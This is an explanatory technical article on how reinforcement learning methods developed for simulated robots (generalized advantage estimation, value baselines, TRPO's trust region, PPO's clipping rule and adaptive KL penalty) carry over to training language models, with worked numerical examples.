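# Techniques carried from continuous-control reinforcement learning into language-model training

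## Learning by trial and error, for a robot and for a language model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For years its best-known uses were games and simulated robots. It is now also a standard stage in training language models, which write text one word or piece of a word at a time.

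Between 2015 and 2017, researchers who trained simulated robots settled on four techniques. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) estimates how much each action helped. A learned baseline predicts future reward, and researchers subtract this prediction to reduce noise. A KL-divergence limit or the clipping rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO) restricts how far one update may change behaviour. An entropy bonus rewards varied behaviour. From 2019, researchers used the same techniques, often with the same default settings, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on human preferences. By 2024, they were also using them to train language models to reason.

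### A walking robot

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics engine, software that computes how jointed bodies move when motors turn their joints and the ground pushes back. Roboti LLC first developed it. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, the AI laboratory DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and opened its source code in May 2022. One standard task that runs on it is controlling a two-legged walker that can move only forward, backward, up and down. In the version documented in Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, the walker has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six hinges.

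The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For the walker it consists of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, the rates at which all of these are changing, and the forward speed. By default it omits the distance already covered, because that doesn't affect how to take the next step. An *action* is a set of six torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The simulator applies the torques for 0.008 seconds and computes the next state. An *episode* is one complete attempt. It ends early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). Otherwise it ends after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. Some bodies are larger, though not enormously so. The humanoid in Gymnasium, for example, has 17 torques and a state of 348 numbers.

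A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Here the rule is a small neural network. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used two hidden layers of 64 units for seven MuJoCo tasks, including the walker. For the walker, a network of that shape has about 5,700 adjustable numbers, called parameters and written collectively as θ. The network takes in the state and outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque, and the motor applies a torque drawn at random from that curve. The randomness lets the robot try different movements, because without it the same state would always lead to the same movement.

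The *reward* is the score for a single step. The walker gets 1 for every step it is still upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. The torque penalty discourages thrashing but is tiny (0.006 with all six motors at full force). The *return* is the total reward over the episode. A walker that only stands for eight seconds collects nearly 1,000, one that walks at a metre per second collects about 2,000, and one that falls after half a second collects around 60.

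Two further quantities turn a return into a judgement on a single action. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return that the policy collects on average from that state onward. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the *advantage* as the difference:

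$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the walker is in mid-stride, in a state with a value of 1,500, and one set of torques makes it stumble, after which it collects 1,200 on average. The advantage of those torques is −300. Now suppose the walker is already toppling, in a state with a value of 40, and a quick step forward raises the average return to 400. The advantage of that step is +360, even though its average return is only a third of the return after the stumble.

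### The policy gradient

All the techniques listed above serve one method of learning, the policy gradient. In words: run the policy, note every action it took, and shift the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. Written out as a sum over a batch of N steps, the formula that Schulman and colleagues give in the 2017 paper is

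$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t | s_t) \times \hat{A}_t$$

Here π is the policy, t counts the steps, and the hat over the A marks an estimate, because the true advantage can't be observed. ∇ is the gradient, the list of how much a quantity would change with a small change to each parameter. The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The sign of the second factor determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. Summing the products and dividing by N averages them over the batch.

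In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert goes through the derivation that explains the logarithm. The aim is to raise the average return, which is the sum over all possible episodes of each episode's probability times its return. Differentiating this sum gives gradients of probabilities, which cannot be estimated by sampling. But the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and substituting this makes the expression an average again, which sampling can estimate. The logarithm also simplifies the probability of an episode, which is a product of the chance of the starting state and, for each step, the policy's chance of the action and the chance that physics leads from there to the next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the physics drop out of the gradient because they do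 not contain θ. The learner therefore needs no equations of motion, only the states, actions and rewards from its own attempts.

The derivation first yields a formula that uses the whole return instead of the advantage. Replacing the return with the advantage leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes much of the noise.

A policy with only two actions is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has a single parameter θ and chooses "left" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), currently 0.25. Left earns a reward of 1 and right earns nothing, so the value is 0.25 and the advantages are +0.75 for left and −0.25 for right. The gradient of the log probability is 1 − p = 0.75 for left and −p = −0.25 for right. A sample of left therefore contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and a sample of right contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. Both are positive, so even a sample of right increases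 θ slightly, which makes left more likely. Left comes up a quarter of the time and right three quarters, so the average contribution is 0.1875. Adding that to θ raises the probability of left from 25 to about 29 percent. The policy then runs again with the new θ, and the cycle repeats. In the 2017 experiments, it repeated across a million steps per task, a little more than two hours of simulated time for the walker.

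### Entropy and KL divergence

Two measures from information theory recur throughout this field. *Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A policy that picks left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits at 90 to 10, 0.08 bits at 99 to 1, and zero if the policy always goes left. Low entropy is desirable in a finished policy that has found the right action. It is a problem during training, because a policy that hardly ever varies its actions produces almost no different actions to compare. For the walker's bell curves, entropy depends only on their widths, and wider curves give higher entropy and more varied torques.

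*KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Lecture slides by Osborne and Keller give an example with two outcomes. If P is (½, ½) and Q is (¾, ¼), then D(P‖Q) = ½ log(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log(½ ÷ ¼) = 0.2075 bits. D(Q‖P) is 0.1887 bits, so the order of the distributions matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The gap widens when one distribution gives an outcome a probability near zero. If Q is instead (0.99, 0.01), D(P‖Q) is about 2.3 bits and D(Q‖P) is about 0.9. Outcomes that are common under the first distribution and rare under the second contribute most to the sum.

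In reinforcement learning the two distributions are usually two policies in the same state, for instance the walker's policy before and after an update.

### Text generation in the same terms

A language model is a policy in the sense above because, given some text, it assigns a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The other terms also carry over, and Han and Hu (2026) define them formally in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The episode is one response, which ends when the model produces a special end token. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is a score for the complete response. In RLHF, that score comes from a network trained on human judgements; for a mathematics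 problem, it can come from a program that checks the answer. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same set-up, except that a response can also end by reaching a maximum length. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives much the same list of equivalents.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the policy gradient applies unchanged. Appending a token is deterministic and no reward arrives before the end, so the advantage of any token but the last is the change in value it causes. For example, suppose a model is answering a question about the capital of Australia and has written "The capital is" so far. If it would go on to answer correctly six times in ten, and a correct answer scores 1, the value is 0.6. If the next token is "Sydney", the value may fall to 0.05, because the model would only rarely correct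 itself, and the advantage of that token would be −0.55. The advantages of all the tokens in a response add up to the final score minus the value of the prompt alone.

One can also treat the entire response as a single action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for this view because, they say, only full responses receive a reward. Lambert's *Lecture 3* presents both views as current practice: PPO with GAE works token by token, while simpler algorithms work on whole responses.

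| | Simulated walker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | 17 numbers for posture and motion | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | Six torques, each a continuous value | One token out of tens of thousands |
| Transition | Physics, unknown to the learner | Appends the token, known exactly |
| Reward | At every step | Usually one score, at the end |
| Episode | Up to 1,000 steps, or until a fall | One response |
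| Policy at the start | Random parameters | Pretrained on a large body of text |
| Discounting | Usual | Usually none |

According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, the physics engine is deterministic unless the user switches on sensor noise, so randomness does not distinguish the robot's world from the text world. Attempts differ because the walker task perturbs the starting pose very slightly and the policy samples its actions. The robot's learner has no formula for what a given torque will do to a falling body, so it has to find out by trying. With text, the effect of an action is already known, because the next state is the old one plus a token.

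The difference in starting points is larger. A walker with random parameters twitches and falls over, and training has to build every useful movement. A language model has already trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, and usually on example responses as well, so most of its tens of thousands of possible actions are already very improbable. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this on a version of the Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a response, about 60 percent of the probability at each step lay on the single most likely token, and more than 90 percent on the top 16. The model's distribution therefore has far less entropy than an even spread over the whole vocabulary, which would have about 15 bits.

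Discounting means multiplying a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every time step of delay. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, gives the textbook reasons: a reward now is better than a reward later, and an endless sum of rewards might otherwise have no finite value. In the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, the goal is still the undiscounted total, and γ is used to reduce noise. This introduces some bias, because discounting largely ignores effects that arrive much later than 1/(1 − γ) time steps after the action. With γ at 0.99, that horizon is 100 time steps, or 0.8 seconds of walking, which is long enough to tell whether a step was a good one. For language models, as Lambert explains, practitioners set γ to 1 because they want to improve the response as a whole. If they kept 0.99, a score at the end of a 1,000-token response would be multiplied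 by about 0.00004 for the first token.

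## 2015: Estimating how much each action helped

The policy gradient multiplies the term for each action by an estimate of that action's advantage. The simplest substitute for the advantage is the return of the whole episode, which gives a gradient that is correct on average but very noisy. A walker takes up to 1,000 actions in an episode, and this method multiplies the terms for all of them by the same number. A clumsy step in a long episode can therefore get more weight than an excellent step in an episode that soon ends in a fall. Schulman and colleagues explain in the 2015 paper that the noise grows with the length of the episode because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. Averaging over more episodes reduces the noise but takes more simulation time.

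An action cannot change rewards that came before it, so the learner can easily remove some of the noise by counting only the rewards from that action onward, often called the reward-to-go. Two sources of noise remain: the general level of the rewards, and how good or lucky the later actions were. A baseline reduces the noise from the general level, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) reduces the noise from later actions.

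### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline is a number b(s) that the learner subtracts from the return before multiplying. It may differ from state to state, but it must not depend on the action the policy has just chosen. Under that condition it has no effect on the average gradient. The proof takes one line:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\,b(s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

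The left side is the average amount that the baseline adds to the gradient in state s. The first equality uses the logarithm identity from the derivation of the policy gradient and moves b(s) in front of the sum, since b(s) is the same for every action. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for any θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For continuous torques, an integral replaces the sum. The version in the 2015 paper is slightly more general because the baseline may depend on all states so far and all earlier actions. If it depended on the current action, it could not move in front of the sum and the proof would fail.

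The two-action policy from the previous section shows how much noise a baseline can remove. That policy chose left a quarter of the time, left earned 1, and right earned nothing. If both actions earned an extra 100, much as the walker earns 1 for every step it stays upright, then without a baseline a sample of left would contribute 0.75 × 101 = 75.75 to the gradient and a sample of right would contribute −0.25 × 100 = −25. The average contribution would still be 0.1875, but as the small difference between two large numbers. The learner would need about 54,000 samples to bring the typical error of its average down to 0.1875. Subtracting the value of the state, 100.25, changes the contributions to 0.5625 and 0.0625, and two samples are enough for the same precision.

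The value V(s) is a natural baseline because the return minus the value is an estimate of the advantage. The true value is unknown, so a second neural network, the value network, learns to predict it. For the robots in the 2015 paper, this network had the same hidden layers as the policy and a single output. Schulman and colleagues also considered predicting the action value Q(s, a), but they preferred V(s) because its smaller input makes it easier to learn and because it allows the estimates described next.

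### From one-step errors to GAE

A reward-to-go minus a value still contains the noise of everything that happens after the action. The learner can cut this noise by waiting only one step and letting the value network predict the rest. This gives the one-step error, also called the temporal-difference residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. V(s_t) is the prediction before the action. The other two terms, the reward received and the discounted value of the new state, add up to an updated prediction. The average of δ for a given action equals that action's advantage if the value network is exact, but errors in the network usually make this average wrong.

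The learner can also wait longer before it relies on a prediction. Adding up k successive errors, each discounted for its delay, gives the k-step estimate:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j\,\delta_{t+j} = \Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j\,r_{t+j}\Big] - V(s_t) + \gamma^k\,V(s_{t+k})$$

The intermediate values cancel. For example, the first error contains +γV(s_{t+1}), and the discounted second error contains −γV(s_{t+1}). A larger k includes more real rewards and relies less on the value network, so the bias falls and the noise rises.

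GAE takes an average over all values of k, so there is no need to pick one. The k-step estimate gets the weight (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. These weights shrink by a factor λ with each extra step and add up to 1. The error δ_{t+l} occurs in every estimate with k greater than l, so its total coefficient is

$$\gamma^l(1-\lambda)\left(\lambda^l+\lambda^{l+1}+\lambda^{l+2}+\dots\right) = (\gamma\lambda)^l$$

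and the whole average reduces to a single sum:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Earlier work on actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value network together, had already proposed this formula. The 2015 paper added a more general analysis and used the formula with large batches and neural networks.

With λ = 0, the estimate is just the first term, δ_t. It has little noise, but any error in the value network affects it directly. With λ = 1, all intermediate values cancel and the estimate is the full discounted return minus V(s_t). The value network then serves only as a baseline, so by the proof above its errors cannot bias the gradient, but the estimate includes all the noise of the later steps.

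### A four-step example

An invented episode has four steps, with γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 4. The value network predicted 6, 5, 2 and 3 for the four states, and the value after the end is 0. The first error is 2 + 5 − 6 = +1, and the others are calculated the same way.

| Step | Reward | Predicted value | δ | Estimate, λ = 0 | Estimate, λ = 0.95 | Estimate, λ = 1 |
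|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | +1 | +1 | +2.71 | +3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | −1 | +1.80 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | +2 | +2 | +2.95 | +3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The column for 0.95 is quickest to fill in from the bottom up, because each estimate equals the error of its own step plus γλ times the estimate below it. Step 4 gives 1, step 3 gives 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.95, step 2 gives −1 + 0.95 × 2.95 = 1.80, and step 1 gives 1 + 0.95 × 1.80 = 2.71. For step 1, the one-, two-, three- and four-step estimates are 1, 0, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.05, 0.0475, 0.045 and 0.857, so their weighted average is also 2.71. The last weight covers all longer estimates too, because nothing happens after step 4.

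The choice of λ matters at step 2. After that action the predicted value of the state fell from 5 to 2, yet the robot went on to collect 5 more. If the value network underrated the new state, the action was fine, and λ = 0 would wrongly make it less probable. If the prediction of 2 was right, the later actions were unusually good or lucky, and λ = 1 would reward the second action for something it did not cause. One episode is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

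In such a short episode, 0.95 gives nearly the same result as 1. The difference grows with the number of steps after the action. An error 14 steps later has a weight of 0.49, and one 100 steps later has a weight of 0.006.

### Why γ and λ cause different biases

Both γ and λ shrink the contribution of later steps, which the final formula weights by powers of their product. But γ also appears inside each δ, where it determines what the value network is supposed to predict. With γ below 1, the network predicts a discounted return, so discounting causes bias even if the value network is perfect.

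Lowering λ introduces bias only if the value network is inaccurate. When the network is exact, the errors at all later steps average to zero regardless of the current action, so giving them less weight reduces noise without adding bias. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, and they suggest this is because lowering λ causes far less bias than lowering γ when the value network is reasonably accurate.

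"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" also describes GAE as a form of reward shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward, where Φ is a function of the state. Ng and colleagues had already proved that this addition does not change which policy is best. If Φ is the value function, the reshaped reward is δ. If that value function is exact, an action's entire effect on average reward appears in the reshaped reward for the same step, so the learner can discount later steps steeply without losing any of it.

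Suppose a badly placed foot makes the walker fall 40 steps later. If the predicted value drops as soon as the foot lands, the first δ contains the full effect of the mistake. If the prediction drops only 30 steps later, when the torso begins to tilt, the drop enters the estimate for that action with a weight of (γλ)^30. That is about 16 percent for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, compared with 74 percent for λ = 1. How low λ can safely go therefore depends on how early the value network's predictions reflect the consequences of an action. The 2015 paper left open exactly how errors in the value network translate into errors in the policy gradient.

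### The experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on four tasks. They varied γ and λ but always updated the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

The smallest task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Each batch contained 20 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The best results, averaged over 21 random seeds, came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99.

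The main task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk in three dimensions. The robot had 10 motors, and its state was described by 33 numbers. The policy and value networks each had three hidden layers, with 100, 50 and 25 units. Over nine trials, the best results came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. After 1,000 updates, the robot had a fast, smooth and stable gait. Each update used 50,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, so the 1,000 updates covered 5.8 days of simulated time. A trial took about two hours on a 16-core machine. The paper describes it as plausible that a real robot could learn this way, if someone could reset it after each fall and keep it from damaging itself.

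The other two tasks needed 200,000 steps per update, so the comparison was narrower, with five trials per setting and γ fixed at 0.995. One control condition had no value network and used the average return at each time step across the batch as its baseline, regardless of the robot's state. For a four-legged robot learning to walk, a value network with λ = 0.96 gave the best results. For the two-legged robot learning to get up from the floor, the value network always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

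The evidence therefore supports using a value network more strongly than it supports any particular λ. The paper recommends values from 0.9 to 0.99 and reports that λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. But λ = 1 did not hurt performance on the getting-up task, and the paper compares nearby settings in detail only for cart-pole and two-legged walking. Later evidence also favours averaging over several values of k. According to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a 2021 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues found that GAE performed better than N-step returns, which use one fixed number of steps.

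All three robot tasks provided a reward at every step. The two-legged walker's reward was its forward speed plus 0.2, minus small penalties for torque and impact force. The four-legged robot's formula was similar, with a bonus of 0.05 instead of 0.2. The constant bonus encouraged longer episodes, because with the penalties alone a policy might learn to end an episode as fast as possible. For getting up, the reward was minus the squared difference between the head's height and 1.5 metres, with a small torque penalty. Every δ therefore included a newly measured reward. When the only reward comes at the end, as with most language-model training, every δ before the last is the difference between two of the value network's predictions.

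### How the value network learned

In the 2015 paper, the value network learned to predict the full discounted return from each state, which corresponds to λ = 1. Its loss was the squared difference between the prediction and this return. The policy learned from advantages computed with a smaller λ.

The paper presents the full return as the simplest choice and gives no deeper argument for it. It mentions in a footnote that targets built with the same λ-weighted sum as the advantages made no noticeable difference to performance. A full return consists only of rewards, so errors in the value network's predictions don't enter its own training targets. A λ-weighted target includes the network's earlier predictions, which makes it less noisy but can preserve their errors.

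The method also limited how far the value network's predictions could move in one update, which kept the network from fitting the latest batch too closely. In each iteration, the learner computed the advantages with the old value network, updated the policy, and only then updated the value network. If it updated the value network first and the network fitted the batch perfectly, every δ could become zero, which would make the policy gradient zero as well.

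### One λ for both networks

Schulman and colleagues kept GAE in PPO, which they published in 2017, but no longer specified the target for the value network. Their value loss is the squared difference between the network's prediction and an undefined quantity, V^targ. Their settings for the MuJoCo robots, a second set of simulated humanoids and Atari games all list a single "GAE parameter", λ = 0.95, with γ = 0.99.

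OpenAI released PPO in a public repository called Baselines in July 2017 and added a reorganized version, ppo2, that November. As the ICLR Blog Track documents, ppo2 computes the target for the value network by adding the advantage to the predicted value. Because GAE computes that advantage, the same λ applies to both the advantage and the target, and the target equals the full return only when λ = 1.

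In *ppo2.py*, the main file of that version, the training function accepts one λ, with a default of 0.95. The accompanying description covers only its role in advantage estimation. The whole calculation is in *Source code for stable_baselines.ppo2.ppo2*, from Stable Baselines, a library derived from Baselines. A loop runs backward through the collected steps and computes each advantage from the one after it, as in the worked example. The next line adds the predicted values to the advantages and stores the sums as "returns". The training step later subtracts the values to recover the advantages, then rescales these to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

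For the four-step episode above, the full returns are 9, 7, 5 and 4. The targets with λ = 0.95 are 8.71, 6.80, 4.95 and 4. With λ = 0, the targets would be 7, 4, 4 and 4.

Convenience probably explains the change, since one pass backward through the data produces both quantities. PPO also learns from segments of fixed length, which for Atari were 128 steps in each of eight parallel games. An Atari episode can last up to 100,000 steps, so the full return is often unknown at the time of the update. That did not make a single λ necessary, however. The basic policy-gradient code in Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library, uses λ = 0.97 for the advantages and computes the value targets separately, as full discounted sums of rewards. Where a segment cuts an episode short, the code adds the predicted value of the last state to complete the sum.

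Other programmers copied the convention from ppo2. The blog post lists Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, two widely used libraries, among those that closely followed the details of ppo2.

Setting λ = 0.95 caused little trouble on the robot tasks. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead enters the value target directly with a weight of about 0.2 percent, compared with 37 percent in a full discounted return. The rest of its influence has to pass through the value network's own predictions, which frequent rewards keep correcting. Researchers training language models to reason found that the same setting failed on long responses with one reward at the end. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to PPO for language models, still has λ = 0.95 in its example configuration, but with γ = 1. It also offers "decoupled GAE", which gives the value network its own λ.

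## 2015 to 2020: Limiting how far the policy moves in one update

Advantage estimates describe the policy that collected the data. Once the policy changes, it chooses different actions and reaches different states, so the old estimates become less accurate. The basic policy gradient avoids this problem by taking one step on each batch of samples and then discarding it. Taking many steps on the same batch would get more use out of samples that are slow to collect.

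The two-action policy used earlier, which chooses left with a probability of 25 percent, shows the danger. Suppose a batch contains a single sample of left that by chance went unusually well, so its estimated advantage is +1. One gradient step with a step size of 1 raises the probability of left to 41 percent, and nine more steps on the same sample raise it to 89 percent. Drawing fresh samples after each step could have corrected for the lucky result.

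Negative advantages cause a similar problem, because the objective (log probability times advantage) then keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Schulman and colleagues report in the 2017 paper that taking several steps on this objective often led to "destructively large policy updates". A robot may not recover from such an update, because a bad policy also collects bad data. For example, if a walking robot starts falling over immediately, it gets no more samples of walking.

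### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, set out to calculate how far a policy can safely move. They started from an exact result that Kakade and Langford had published in 2002: the return of a new policy equals the return of the old policy plus the old policy's advantages, added up over the states and actions of the new policy. Using this result directly would require samples from the new policy. TRPO replaces it with an approximation, the surrogate objective, which needs only samples from the old policy:

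$$L(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right]$$

J is the average discounted return and 𝔼 is an average over the samples. The fraction is the probability ratio, which corrects for the new policy choosing the sampled action more or less often than the old one. If the two-action policy raises the probability of left from 25 to 50 percent, the ratio is 2 for left and ⅔ for right. The advantages were +0.75 and −0.25, so the average is 0.25 × 2 × 0.75 − 0.75 × ⅔ × 0.25 = 0.25. This equals the increase in the true average reward, from 0.25 to 0.5.

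The surrogate is exact here because there is only one state. In a walking task, new actions lead to new states, but the surrogate still averages over the states that the old policy visited. The paper gives a limit on the resulting error:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s D\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

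The true return of the new policy is at least the surrogate minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. A_max is the size of the largest advantage. In one of the paper's two proofs, both policies act with the same random numbers, so that they disagree in any state with a probability of at most α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement in an episode but not for later ones, so an error requires at least two disagreements and grows with α², which is never larger than the KL divergence.

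The penalty is zero for the old policy, and the two sides are equal. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side therefore has a higher true return than the old one, and an algorithm that always maximises the right-hand side can never make the policy worse.

This guarantee is too cautious to be useful in practice. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max. A KL divergence of 0.01 would give a penalty of 396 times A_max, but the surrogate can rise by at most 100 times A_max, so the formula could not guarantee any improvement at that distance. Schulman and colleagues noted that this penalty would make the steps very small, and that it was hard to find a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. They used a fixed limit instead:

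$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,\hat{A}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \delta$$

The policies within this limit form the trust region. δ was 0.01 in all the experiments. For a walker with six torques, this limit lets the centre of each bell curve move by about 6 percent of its standard deviation if the widths of the curves stay the same.

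The limit applies to the average KL divergence over the sampled states, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. The team could test the per-state limit only on cart-pole, where learning was somewhat slower. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gave a theoretical justification for using the average and a bound on the worst-case loss of performance that depends on δ.

Each TRPO update has three stages. The algorithm first finds the direction that most increases the surrogate for a given KL divergence. This step uses the curvature of the KL divergence, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, but the algorithm computes only the matrix's products with vectors, so it never has to store the matrix itself. Next, it calculates how far it can move in that direction before reaching the KL limit δ. Because both calculations are approximate, it then checks the actual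 surrogate and KL divergence, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL divergence is within the limit. Without this check, some steps were so large that performance collapsed.

In simulated experiments, TRPO trained policies to swim, hop and walk. The most informative comparison was with the natural policy gradient, which updates the policy in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed limit. Even with the best of several step sizes, it did not produce policies that moved the hopper or the walker forward.

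### PPO's clipping rule

TRPO is complicated to program and doesn't work with networks that contain random noise, or with a single network that serves as both policy and value network. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO in 2017 to get similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps, and to take many of them on each batch. On MuJoCo tasks, each batch had 2,048 time steps. PPO went through it ten times in groups of 64, taking 320 gradient steps before collecting new data.

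PPO changes the objective so that it stops rewarding large changes. With r for the probability ratio, the clipped objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows the result for advantages of +2 and −2.

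| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 (inside) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises the probability |
| +2 | 1.5 (above) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 0.6 (below) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.9 (inside) | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | Lowers the probability |
| −2 | 0.6 (below) | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
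| −2 | 1.5 (above) | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the probability |

Inside the interval, clipping has no effect, and each sample pushes its action's probability in the usual direction. Outside the interval, clipping removes that push only if the probability has already moved in that direction. If a good action is already 1.5 times as likely as before, the minimum stays at 2.4 even if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero once a bad action has become much less likely.

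But a ratio can also move in the wrong direction. All samples share the same network, so a step that makes one action more likely can make another good action less likely. For that second action, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the sample's gradient still raises the action's probability. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum, so such samples also lost their gradient, and the resulting objective performed extremely badly.

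Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, because the current policy is still the old policy and every ratio is 1. It therefore never affects an algorithm that takes only one step per batch. The interval also limits relative changes, so an action with a probability of 50 percent can rise to 60 percent before clipping starts, but one with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent. Wang and colleagues point out that this can trap a policy that initially gives the best action a low probability. The same objection came up again in language-model training, where the actions are tokens.

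### An adaptive KL penalty

The 2017 paper also tested an alternative to clipping, which subtracts a KL penalty from the ratio-weighted advantage:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[r\hat{A} - \beta\,D(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

The best β varies between tasks and between stages of training on one task, so the algorithm adjusts it. After each policy update, it measures the average KL divergence from the old policy and compares this with a target. If the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles for the next update. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. Otherwise, β stays the same. With a target of 0.01, for example, β doubles when the divergence is above 0.015 and halves when it is below about 0.0067.

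The rule adjusts β only after an update, so a single update can still miss the target widely. According to the paper, this was rare, and neither the factors 1.5 and 2 nor the initial β mattered much. The penalty measures the distance from the previous policy, which changes with every batch, while the later penalty in language-model training measures the distance from a frozen reference model.

### The test on seven MuJoCo tasks

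Schulman and colleagues compared these methods on seven MuJoCo tasks, with three random seeds per task. They scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Each number in the table is the average score over all 21 runs.

| Limit on the policy change | Settings tested | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
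| Clipping, ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive penalty, target KL | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty, β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

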